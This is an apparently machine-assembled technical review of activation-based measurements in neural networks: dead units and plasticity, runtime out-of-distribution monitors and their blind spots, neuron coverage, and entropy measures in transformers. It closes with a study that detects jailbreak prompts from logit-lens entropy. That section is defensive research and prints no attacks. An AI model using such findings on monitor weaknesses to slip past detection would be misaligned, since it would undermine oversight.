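A unit scores 0 in the batch version if it is off for every input or on for every input. ReLU is flat below zero, so a unit that is always off receives no gradient to adjust its incoming weights. Such a unit is called dead, and it can become active again only if earlier layers change or new inputs turn it on. A unit that is always on still learns, but it no longer adds a bend to the function. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) calls these units linearized and counts them separately from dead units, while OUI gives both the same score.

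Dormancy is a looser condition, met when a unit's average output is small compared with the average for its layer. It depends on the size of the unit's outputs as well as how often it is active, so rescaling a unit can make it dormant without changing the network's function or activation patterns.

Researchers track dead units because networks trained on one new task after another can gradually lose the ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. In a sequence of image-classification tasks, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) counted a unit as dead if it was off for all of 2,000 sampled images. At a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25 percent of units were dead after 800 tasks. In reinforcement learning, *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that only a tiny fraction of units still produced nonzero outputs after the environment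 had changed repeatedly.

One remedy for inactive units is to reset them throughout training. Sokar and colleagues, who described dormant units in reinforcement learning in 2023, proposed a method called ReDo that does this, as *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) recounts. But *PRIME* (2026) points out that ReDo's activation scores can't distinguish expendable units from those that still receive strong gradients while the network adapts. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) instead identifies inactive units by the size of their gradients. In its test on a simulated walking dog, agents with more low-gradient units performed worse.

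Researchers disagree about whether dead and dormant units cause the loss of plasticity or only accompany it. The 2023 image-classification study argues that they are one cause, because methods that keep units alive also preserve more of the network's ability to learn. But those methods may also help in other ways. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) found that units also become similar to one another, a change that the batch version of OUI can't detect.

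In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with evolutionary methods, which change weights by random mutation and selection. Over sequences of 20 tasks, the share of dormant units kept rising under PPO but not under evolution. Task changes alone therefore don't produce dormant units, and Nisioti and colleagues suspect gradient-based training is responsible. The result doesn't show that dormancy is harmless under PPO, because mutation can still change a unit that receives no gradient. They also measured dormancy in a network with the population's average weights, which may not resemble any network the genetic algorithm selected.

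A rising share of dead units is still a reasonable warning sign when gradient-based training has to continue on new data. It is less informative in a single short run, since the 2024 study found that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks.

### Steering by the indicator

The 2025 paper suggests adjusting weight decay automatically to keep OUI within the recommended range. In a later position paper, *OUI as a Structural Observable* (Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers warn that this could change OUI without improving the learning it is supposed to reflect.

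Even an untrained network can score 1 on the batch version of OUI if each unit's bias is set so that exactly half of a batch turns the unit on. Weight decay influences OUI less directly, and the network still has to reduce its loss. But the evidence linking OUI to good results comes from runs in which nobody was controlling it, and the link may not hold once a controller pushes OUI towards a chosen value. Validation loss, which the controller doesn't use, is then needed to check whether the network has improved.

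There may be no single OUI value that suits every network. Actors and critics did best at different values even within the same agent, and the position paper concludes that a good range depends on a network's role, its task and the stage of training. For this reason, OUIDecay doesn't use a fixed target, but its assumption that layers with higher OUI need more decay is also untested.

All four papers on OUI come from the same group, and the position paper adds no new experiments. No independent replication appears to have been published as of October 2026, though the group has released the code for the weight-decay study and for OUIDecay. A useful replication would fix the range of 0.6 to 0.8 in advance, apply it to new networks and datasets with several seeds, and compare the resulting choices with those based on validation accuracy at the same epoch.

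## Flagging unfamiliar inputs to a trained network

People running a trained network want to know whether each new input resembles the data it was trained on. The network's output doesn't show this directly, because a classifier trained on ten digits assigns one of those digits to every image, including a photograph of a cat. A monitor is a separate program that reads the network's internal states and raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution". The right response to an alarm depends on the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a monitor has to detect both single odd inputs and gradual shifts in the data, and that each alert may call for a different action.

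The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the network's output confidence falls below a threshold. Classifiers usually apply softmax, which converts their outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these serves as the confidence. This check takes almost no extra computation, so a monitor that uses hidden-layer activations is worth having only if it does better. It might, because networks are often confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. *TRIM* (2026) also points out that if an object detector overlooks an object entirely, there may be no detection, and so no confidence to check.

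### Storing the patterns behind correct answers

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor directly from on/off states:

1. After training, run the training inputs through the network again and record the activation pattern of a late layer, where units tend to respond to high-level features.
2. For each class, store the patterns of the inputs that the network classified correctly.
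3. Choose a radius $\gamma$, and add every pattern within Hamming distance $\gamma$ of a stored one. The enlarged set is the class's "comfort zone".
4. When the network assigns a class to a new input, raise an alarm if the input's pattern lies outside that class's comfort zone.

If 001 is the only stored pattern, a radius of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000.

A larger radius causes fewer false alarms but more missed errors. Suppose a layer has five units, and the stored patterns for one class are 11000 and 11100. The network assigns six new inputs to this class, three of them wrongly.

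| New pattern | Network's answer | Distance to nearest stored pattern | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 | Right | 0 | – | – | – |
| 11010 | Right | 1 | Alarm | – | – |
| 10110 | Right | 2 | Alarm | Alarm | – |
| 01100 | Wrong | 1 | Alarm | – | – |
| 01110 | Wrong | 2 | Alarm | Alarm | – |
| 00111 | Wrong | 4 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Radius 0 gives two false alarms and no misses, radius 1 gives one of each, and radius 2 gives no false alarms and two misses. Cheng and colleagues choose the radius using labelled validation data, increasing it until an alarm is reasonably likely to indicate an error.

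They tested the monitor on a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier. In the digit classifier, they monitored a layer of 40 units. In the traffic-sign classifier, they monitored 21 of the 84 units in a layer, and only for the stop-sign class. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures and the digit classifier's error rate of 1.19 percent.

| Classifier | Radius | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are errors | Errors caught |
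|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | – |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | – |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | – |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | – |

At radius 0, the monitor catches 69 percent of the errors on digits and raises false alarms on 6.9 percent of the correctly classified images. Most alarms are still false because errors are rare. At radius 2, false alarms fall to 0.4 percent, but the monitor catches only 16 percent of the errors.

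The stop-sign results look better. Raising the radius from 0 to 3 removes most of the alarms, and 54.54 percent of those that remain are for images the network misclassified. But the sample is probably small. The percentages fit a total of 240 images, with 8 errors among 79 alarms at radius 0 and 6 among 11 at radius 3.

These experiments used ordinary validation images, so they measure how well the monitor finds mistakes on familiar kinds of data, not how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Cheng and colleagues also didn't compare the monitor with output confidence. They could easily have flagged the 7.66 percent of digit images with the lowest confidence and counted the errors among them.

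The comfort zones can become very large. With 40 units, a radius of 2 expands each stored pattern into 821 patterns. Cheng and colleagues therefore store the zones in binary decision diagrams, a compressed form that in practice handles up to about 200 units. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes later monitors that drop the diagrams and count differing bits directly. Counting bits removes the storage problem but not saturation, which would make a monitor with radius 0 flag nearly every input in a wide layer.

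### New patterns and wrong answers

In the three-unit XOR network, a monitor can raise an alarm on an input that the network classifies correctly. Suppose an output above 0.5 means class 1, and the four corners are the training data. The monitor then stores the patterns 100 and 010 for class 1, and 000 and 111 for class 0. A slightly noisy version of the corner (1, 0), such as (0.9, 0.05), has the pattern 110 and the output 0.95. The network correctly assigns it to class 1, but a monitor with radius 0 raises an alarm because no training input had that pattern.

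The monitor can also make the opposite, more serious error of accepting an input that is nothing like the training data. For example, the input (50, −100) has the pattern 100 and the output 50, so the network assigns it to class 1 and the monitor accepts it. This can happen because activation regions can extend without limit, and the network applies the same affine map throughout each region. A familiar pattern therefore doesn't show that an input is close to the training data or that the network's answer is right.

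Recording the units' outputs as well as their states would catch this input, but not every unfamiliar one. At (−100, −100), all three hidden units output 0, as they do at (0, 0), so no monitor that reads only this layer or later ones can tell the two inputs apart.

### Boxes around activation values

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that records, for each class, the lowest and highest output of every unit in a layer over the correctly classified training inputs. These ranges form a box in the space of the layer's outputs, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new input falls outside the box for its predicted class.

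In the XOR network, the class 1 inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the hidden outputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The box allows values from 0 to 1 for the first two units and only 0 for the third. It correctly rejects (50, −100), whose first hidden output is 50, and correctly accepts (0.9, 0.05), both of which the pattern monitor got wrong.

But a box doesn't capture which values occur together. The box in this example also contains (0.5, 0.5, 0), halfway between the two training points. To make the boxes tighter, Henzinger and colleagues group each class's outputs into clusters and then draw a box around each cluster. Too many clusters would bring back the false alarms. With one cluster per training point, each box would shrink to a single point, and the monitor would reject (0.9, 0.05) again.

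In tests of the method, image classifiers were trained on some of a dataset's classes, and the others were treated as unfamiliar. Confidence thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, included for comparison, performed poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because it often classified images from the other classes with near-total confidence. Combining confidence with boxes did not clearly improve on boxes alone.

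Enlarging the boxes has the same effect as increasing the radius of a pattern monitor. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9 percent removed all false alarms.

Henzinger and colleagues also compared their box monitor with one that stores patterns. With 8 gigabytes of memory, they could build the pattern monitor for a layer of 40 units but not for one of 84. They report that on MNIST the box monitor took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images, against 48 and 17 seconds for the pattern monitor. The 8 seconds seem to leave out the clustering, which took 159 seconds according to their table of running times, so the box monitor was probably slower to build, though faster to use.

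On/off states and boxes both describe a unit's value by the interval that contains it. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) covers both by encoding that interval with several bits per unit instead of one. Two bits can encode four intervals, whose boundaries can include the unit's lowest and highest training values.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a score

An input just outside a box gets the same alarm as one far outside it. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) instead count how many recorded values lie outside their ranges, and take the smallest count over the boxes of the predicted class. In fully connected networks, they cluster the training inputs by the Hamming distance between their on/off patterns, then build each cluster's box from pre-activations. For convolutional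 layers, they record each filter's lowest and highest values and the share of positions at which it is on.

*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) scores an input by the number of units whose values fall outside their normal range, without using classes or clusters. A unit's normal range covers its values on the training data, except for a small share at each end. If that share is 1 percent, an ordinary input has about 2 percent of its units out of range, and an unfamiliar one should have noticeably more.

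The metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The other methods in the table are general anomaly detectors that don't use the classifier. For both kinds of images, the classifier was a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

| Test data | RangeAD (0.1% cut-offs) | Isolation Forest | Autoencoder | DeepSVDD |
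|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions with animals | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.883 |
| Astronomy images | 0.959 | 0.498 | 0.186 | 0.676 |
| City sounds | 0.914 | 0.694 | 0.800 | 0.793 |

On 12 tabular datasets, RangeAD averaged at least 0.79, and the best of 18 competitors averaged 0.76. The image results are more impressive, but astronomy images are very different from the everyday objects in ImageNet. None of the competitors uses the classifier's confidence, so the results show that a trained classifier's internal values help to detect anomalies, but not that they are more informative than its output.

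### Neuron coverage as a measure of testing

Software engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, because tests can't reveal a bug in code they never run. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six units. Four exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 4/6 = 0.67. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers coverage to 0.17, because only one unit exceeds it.

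The DeepXplore system alters inputs to raise coverage and make similar networks give different outputs. Its inputs reached 34.4 percent higher coverage on average than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3 percent.

Coverage can approach its maximum quickly, though. If every unit is on for a tenth of the inputs, 25 independent inputs turn on about 93 percent of the units at least once. Coverage also doesn't measure which units are on together. In the XOR network, the input (1, 1) turns on all three units, so testing it alone gives full coverage but leaves six of the seven regions untested.

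Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether higher coverage makes better tests. They added a term that rewards more varied activations to two standard adversarial attacks, and generated 2,095 sets of test inputs for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher (44 negative correlations).

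The study's design may explain part of the negative result. It counted successful attacks as defects, and searching for attacks that also raise coverage means pursuing two goals at once. The researchers warn against using coverage as a goal for generating tests, but they don't call it useless. However, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of earlier work, also found coverage-driven methods less effective than gradient-based ones.

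Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, measures coverage with the variances and covariances of the units' outputs instead of thresholds. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a unit the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more tests with the values 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's developers suggested ignoring tests that don't raise the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42 percent between orders. They also argue that coverage differs from diversity, so checking that a coverage measure ranks more diverse test sets higher doesn't validate it.

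### Using coverage to detect unfamiliar inputs

Coverage may be more useful for assessing new inputs than for checking whether tests have exercised every unit. In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) check whether the training data have exercised the unit states that a new input produces.

Their unit state is not the on/off state. They multiply the unit's output by a gradient, which measures how a change in that output would affect the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and a uniform guess. They then squeeze the product into the range from 0 to 1. A histogram over training images gives the density $\kappa_i$ of unit $i$'s states, and the coverage of a new state $\hat z_i$ is

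$$\Phi_i(\hat z_i) = \frac{\min(\kappa_i(\hat z_i),\, r)}{r}.$$

With $r = 1$, a state with density 0.3 scores 0.3, and any state with density 1 or more scores 1. The monitor averages the scores over the units in each layer, adds these averages, and raises an alarm if the total is low.

The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method misses when it wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar images. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training examples in a hidden layer, while OpenMax uses output confidence. ViM was the strongest competitor on CIFAR-100.

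| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Activation coverage | KNN | ViM | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of four datasets | 18.3% | 24.3% | 25.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of four datasets | 40.1% | 53.7% | 50.7% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 (scenes) only | 73.6% | 60.7% | 61.6% | 54.9% |

Activation coverage has the best averages, but its performance depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input. It misses nearly three quarters of the scene photographs (last row) and does considerably worse on them than output confidence.

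Liu and colleagues report that their method, activation coverage, has the best AUROC on ImageNet when averaged over two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On the ResNet-50 alone, it averages 95.3 percent, slightly below the 95.7 percent of a competing method, ASH. But ASH falls to about chance on the vision transformer, so the advantage of activation coverage is mainly its consistency across networks.

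In one ImageNet test with a single layer, using the gradient instead of raw outputs cut the share of unfamiliar images the monitor missed from 35.7 to 16.6 percent. The gradient shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches a uniform guess, so it brings the network's confidence into the score. The method's success therefore does not show that hidden activations alone are enough to detect unfamiliar images. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10, making the squeezing function ten times steeper than the best tested value raised the share of missed images from 23.5 to 92.7 percent.

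Liu and colleagues also use the histograms to choose between checkpoints of a training run, on the theory that a network is more robust if its training data cover more of each unit's range. Averaged over four datasets, this coverage score tracked accuracy on new kinds of images better than ordinary validation accuracy did, for all four networks tested. The chosen checkpoints were only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

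### Predicting failures from the spectra of activations

Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trains a second network to predict when a classifier, a ResNet-50 with 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, is wrong. At five points in the classifier, the method flattens each filter's output map into a sequence and treats it as a signal. It computes 64 features from a short-time Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each frequency occurs in successive stretches of the signal. Another 32 come from a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine variation, and 16 are simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network takes the five sets of features in order and outputs a probability of failure. This network is trained first on the classifier's natural errors, then on rotated, shifted and noisy images,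 and finally on adversarial examples.

The idea behind the design is that errors disturb the passage of information from layer to layer. Arunan measures this as spectral drift, the distance between the Fourier spectra of consecutive activations $A_k$ and $A_{k+1}$:

$$D_k = \lVert \mathcal{F}(A_k) - \mathcal{F}(A_{k+1}) \rVert_2 .$$

Average drift was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, a statistically significant but tiny difference. If drift is roughly normally distributed in both groups, the reported effect size corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, so drift alone is hardly better than guessing at telling wrong answers from right ones.

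The full monitor's AUROC averaged 0.790 over three random seeds, with individual scores of 0.909, 0.500 (chance level) and 0.962. Output confidence scored 0.505, and ODIN, the best baseline, scored 0.557.

Removing the Fourier features raised the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958. That comparison used a single seed, and results vary so much between seeds that the increase may be chance. Still, no result shows that the Fourier features help. With a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, the monitor scored only 0.519.

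Two further problems make the good runs hard to trust. The monitor was both trained and evaluated on validation-set errors, and the paper does not say whether it kept the two groups separate. If the images overlap, the monitor may have memorised which ones the classifier gets wrong. The baselines are also suspiciously weak. An AUROC of 0.505 for output confidence means that the classifier was about as confident when wrong as when right, which would be very unusual for an image classifier with 94 percent accuracy. Testing both methods on errors from images that the monitor had never seen, with more seeds, would show whether its advantage is real.

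## Adapting the measurements to transformers and language models

Most of the results so far come from ReLU networks that classify images. Language models are transformers, and current ones rarely use ReLU. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. In each layer, an attention block mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each hidden state separately. The feed-forward networks contain the units whose on/off states one could record.

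### What no longer holds

Many transformers use the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For a pre-activation of −1, GELU gives −0.16 and SiLU gives −0.27, where ReLU would give 0. A unit below zero therefore still passes on a signal. As de Mello Koch and Ghosh point out, GELU has no sharp boundary between active and inactive, so the input space has no exact regions with one affine map each.

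The most common design in current language models, SwiGLU, departs further from ReLU. *Prox* (2026) gives its formula for a hidden state $x$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)W_{\text{down}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each unit computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate value and an input value, and multiplies the input value by the SiLU of the gate value. Even with ReLU in place of SiLU, a unit that is on would output the product of two weighted sums, which is quadratic and not affine. The sign of the gate value also doesn't determine the sign of the unit's output.

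Attention isn't piecewise linear either. It averages information from different tokens using weights that depend on the hidden states, so the output isn't affine even in regions where no feed-forward unit switches on or off.

Pattern counts would saturate immediately in a language model, because almost every token would produce a different pattern. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 units in each feed-forward layer, so the pattern entropy over 500,000 tokens would be close to its maximum of 18.9 bits. Bit-flip rates avoid this problem, and Pérez-Corral and colleagues recorded them in transformers with ReLU units.

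Several substitutes use the entropy formula, but they apply it to different quantities.

| Measure | What goes into the entropy formula |
|---|---|
| Pattern entropy | Frequencies of on/off patterns over the probe inputs |
| Linear Mapping Number | Eigenvalues of a matrix that records how straight the output is between pairs of inputs |
| Matrix-based entropy | Eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between hidden states |
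| Logit-lens entropy | Next-token probabilities decoded from a middle layer |
| Output entropy | The model's actual next-token probabilities |

### Sign masks on smooth units

The simplest adaptation ignores the activation function's smoothness and applies the ReLU on/off rule unchanged, with $m_i = 1$ if $z_i > 0$ and $m_i = 0$ otherwise. The resulting list of states is a sign mask. Some researchers instead set a small positive threshold on the unit's output. The mask records which units respond clearly, but not how strongly they respond or how negative pre-activations differ from one another.

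Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, tested how much information the masks retain in GPT-2 Small. He counted a unit as on if its GELU output exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to a pre-activation above about 0.18. He also fitted the best linear approximation to each feed-forward network and used the remaining error to measure how nonlinearly each token was processed. The on/off states and the continuous outputs were about equally accurate at predicting whether a token needed nonlinear processing (79.2 and 78.8 percent). The on/off states explained 22 percent of the variance in the size of the correction, compared with 36 percent for the continuous outputs.

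In layer 11, Balogh identified seven units that were usually on for tokens processed nearly linearly and one that was usually on for tokens processed highly nonlinearly. The eighth unit was on for 94.7 percent of tokens when the other seven were all off, and for 0.5 percent when they were all on. This difference of about 94 percentage points depended considerably on the threshold, shrinking to 66 when he raised it to 0.5 and to 23 when he raised it to 1.

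None of 1,000 random sets of eight units with roughly similar on-rates showed such a large difference. But Balogh had selected the real units from 3,072 because their rates changed most with nonlinearity, and he didn't select the random sets that way. He also found no difference in an untrained GPT-2, but he seems to have examined the units with the same index numbers, which are arbitrary in an untrained network. A fairer control would repeat the whole selection in the untrained network.

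Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, showed that the values a sign mask discards can matter a great deal. They set negative pre-activations to zero in the few units whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve, and left positive ones alone. For any given input to the layer, this doesn't change the sign mask.

Changing a selected 2 percent of the units in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.) Doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5 percent. Changing random units had a much smaller effect. To match the damage from changing a selected 1 percent, Kong and colleagues had to change the 20 to 50 percent of units with the most bell-shaped distributions, depending on the model.

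The selected units were especially important for grammar. In Llama, changing 1 percent of them sharply lowered accuracy on tests that pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, but raised the error on eight other benchmarks by only about 4 points on average. Changing the larger group raised that error by about 11 points but left accuracy on the grammar tests largely intact. Two language models with identical sign masks in a layer can therefore behave very differently.

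Kong and colleagues also followed these units through the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The units' distributions became distinctive within the first 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens. Their weights changed more than average early in training and less than average later. The researchers chose the units at the final checkpoint, which guarantees that the units end up distinctive but not that they become distinctive early.

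### The Linear Mapping Number

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, generalised the count of linear regions to networks with any activation function. Their Linear Mapping Number (LMN) measures how straight the network's output is along the line between each pair of inputs, instead of looking for boundaries. For inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, they evaluate the network at 21 evenly spaced points on the line between them. For each of the $K$ outputs, they then compute $r_k^2$, the squared correlation between the output and the position on the line. With $\mu_i$ for the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix $L$, the definition is

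$$L_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\mu_i|}{\sum_j |\mu_j|}, \qquad \mathrm{LMN} = 2^{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}.$$

If the inputs form $c$ groups of equal size, with $L_{ij} = 1$ within groups and 0 between them, the LMN is $c$. An affine function has an LMN of 1.

The LMN doesn't always equal the number of linear regions, because it depends on the shape of a bend as well as on whether there is one. For example, the function $\max(0, x - 0.5)$ has two regions, and the inputs 0 and 1 lie in different ones. Between these inputs, the output is flat for the first half and rises for the second, so its squared correlation with position is about 0.80. The eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and the LMN is 1.38. The V-shaped function $|x - 0.5|$ also has two regions, but its squared correlation is 0 and its LMN is 2.

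Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a tiny variation in an almost constant output counts as much as a large one. The LMN also doesn't show which units cause the nonlinearity.

Liu and colleagues tracked the LMN in three-layer SiLU networks that learned addition modulo 31, the composition of permutations, and exclusive-or on five-digit binary numbers. In the addition task, the untrained network was close to linear. It became more complex until about step 200, by which point it had memorised the training examples, and then became simpler until it generalised at about step 7,600. The LMN fell steadily between these two steps, while training accuracy was already perfect. It also fell during this stage in the other two tasks, and it had a more linear relationship with the test loss than the overall size of the weights did.

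On the exclusive-or task, the LMN rose again from about 15 to about 20 after the network generalised, then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes treats the digit pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) as one case and sometimes as two, which gives $5 \times 3$ or $5 \times 4$ mappings. They didn't examine the network's internals to check this.

A single LMN value is hard to interpret because both an untrained network and one that has generalised can have a low value. The results also depend on the layer. The decline appeared in measurements from the first hidden layer to the output, but the values for the embedding layer and the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorisation.

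The LMN is impractical for large models because 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, which take about 10 million evaluations. Also, in a language model, most points on the line between two tokens' input vectors don't correspond to any token, so the measure would largely describe inputs that never occur.

### The entropy of hidden states

Matrix-based entropy measures how widely a set of hidden states spreads over different directions. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, put $N$ hidden states in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and compute all their dot products, $K = ZZ^\top$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$ show how much of the total squared length lies along each independent direction. Divided by their sum, they add up to 1, and their entropy is

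$$S(Z) = -\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(K)} \log_2 \frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(K)}.$$

Two identical hidden states, (1, 0) and (1, 0), give a matrix in which every entry is 1. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so the shares are 1 and 0 and the entropy is 0 bits. The orthogonal states (1, 0) and (0, 1) give eigenvalues of 1 and 1, so the shares are one half each and the entropy is 1 bit.

The table adds three more pairs and compares the result with pattern entropy, counting entries above zero as on.

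| Two hidden states | Eigenvalue shares | Matrix-based entropy | Pattern entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 and 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (10, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |

Matrix-based entropy can distinguish hidden states that have the same pattern, as in the third row, and it doesn't saturate just because every token has its own pattern. But it treats opposite hidden states as identical, and one hidden state with a very large norm can push it close to zero. It also gives no information about individual units, because rotating all the hidden states leaves it unchanged.

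Skean and colleagues apply the measure to the hidden states of all tokens in one text (prompt entropy) and to the average hidden states of many texts, one per text (dataset entropy). Dataset entropy therefore measures how differently the model represents different texts.

In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy was much lower in the middle layers than near either end. In BERT, which reads text in both directions instead of predicting the next token, it changed little with depth. Among image transformers, the dip appeared in one that predicts image patches in sequence, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to training on sequential prediction. In similar measurements of newer models in *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), the entropy in Llama-3.1-8B drops sharply after the first layer and peaks around layer 27, and Qwen3-4B also has high values on both sides of a dip.

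The dip developed during pretraining. Over Pythia's checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, prompt entropy fell steadily in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase. Skean and colleagues interpret the fall as growing compression of the text. It could also occur because a few tokens acquire very long hidden states, as in the last row of the table. The dip appeared mainly after each block's output was added to the running hidden state, where very large values can persist from layer to layer. Rescaling all hidden states to the same length before computing the entropy would show how much of the dip remains.

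Low entropy isn't good or bad in itself. On 32 text tasks, some middle layer usually gave better results than the last layer, which Skean and colleagues attribute to compression. But they also found higher entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math, a model further trained on mathematical reasoning, than in the ordinary Qwen 2.5, and they interpret this as a sign that the math model retains more context.

Entropy also depends on the input text. Repeating tokens lowered the entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, random tokens raised it in the early layers, and longer prompts had higher entropy.

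### Decoding a middle layer

A language model ends by multiplying the last hidden state by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turning the scores into probabilities with softmax. The logit lens applies this final step to a hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ from an earlier layer $\ell$. The entropy of the result is

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U h_t^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad H_t^{(\ell)} = -\sum_v p_t^{(\ell)}(v) \log p_t^{(\ell)}(v),$$

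where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This measures how undecided the layer's provisional prediction is after token $t$. If the prediction is split evenly between eight tokens, the entropy is 3 bits. That holds for a single hidden state, whereas matrix-based entropy describes how a set of them differ.

Logit-lens entropy reflects only the part of a hidden state that $W_U$ turns into a prediction. It can also be misleading, because ordinary training fits $W_U$ to the last layer, and earlier layers may encode information differently.

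### Detecting jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to give an answer its safety training would otherwise prevent. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tested whether logit-lens entropy could identify jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. They computed entropy after each token of the prompt at eight layers and used simple statistics of the resulting sequence as scores, without training a classifier.

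The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the benign ones from UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Two of the scores measure a trend. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if entropy rises with every token and −1 if it always falls. "Monotonicity" is the share of steps in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which was downward for Llama and Qwen and upward for Gemma. The table gives the AUROC about 69 percent of the way through each network, averaged over the six pairs of harmful and benign datasets.

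| Score | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Mean entropy | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Highest entropy | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.842 |
| Standard deviation of entropy | 0.638 | 0.939 | 0.585 |

Monotonicity beats mean entropy in all three models, but static statistics are also informative, so the broader claim that only trends are useful is too strong. The highest entropy is the best of these scores for Gemma, and the standard deviation nearly matches monotonicity for Qwen. In Llama's final layer, mean entropy does better than monotonicity (0.912 against 0.865). The figures in the last three rows may be slightly too high, since they come from an appendix that seems to choose the better direction for each combination of score and dataset.

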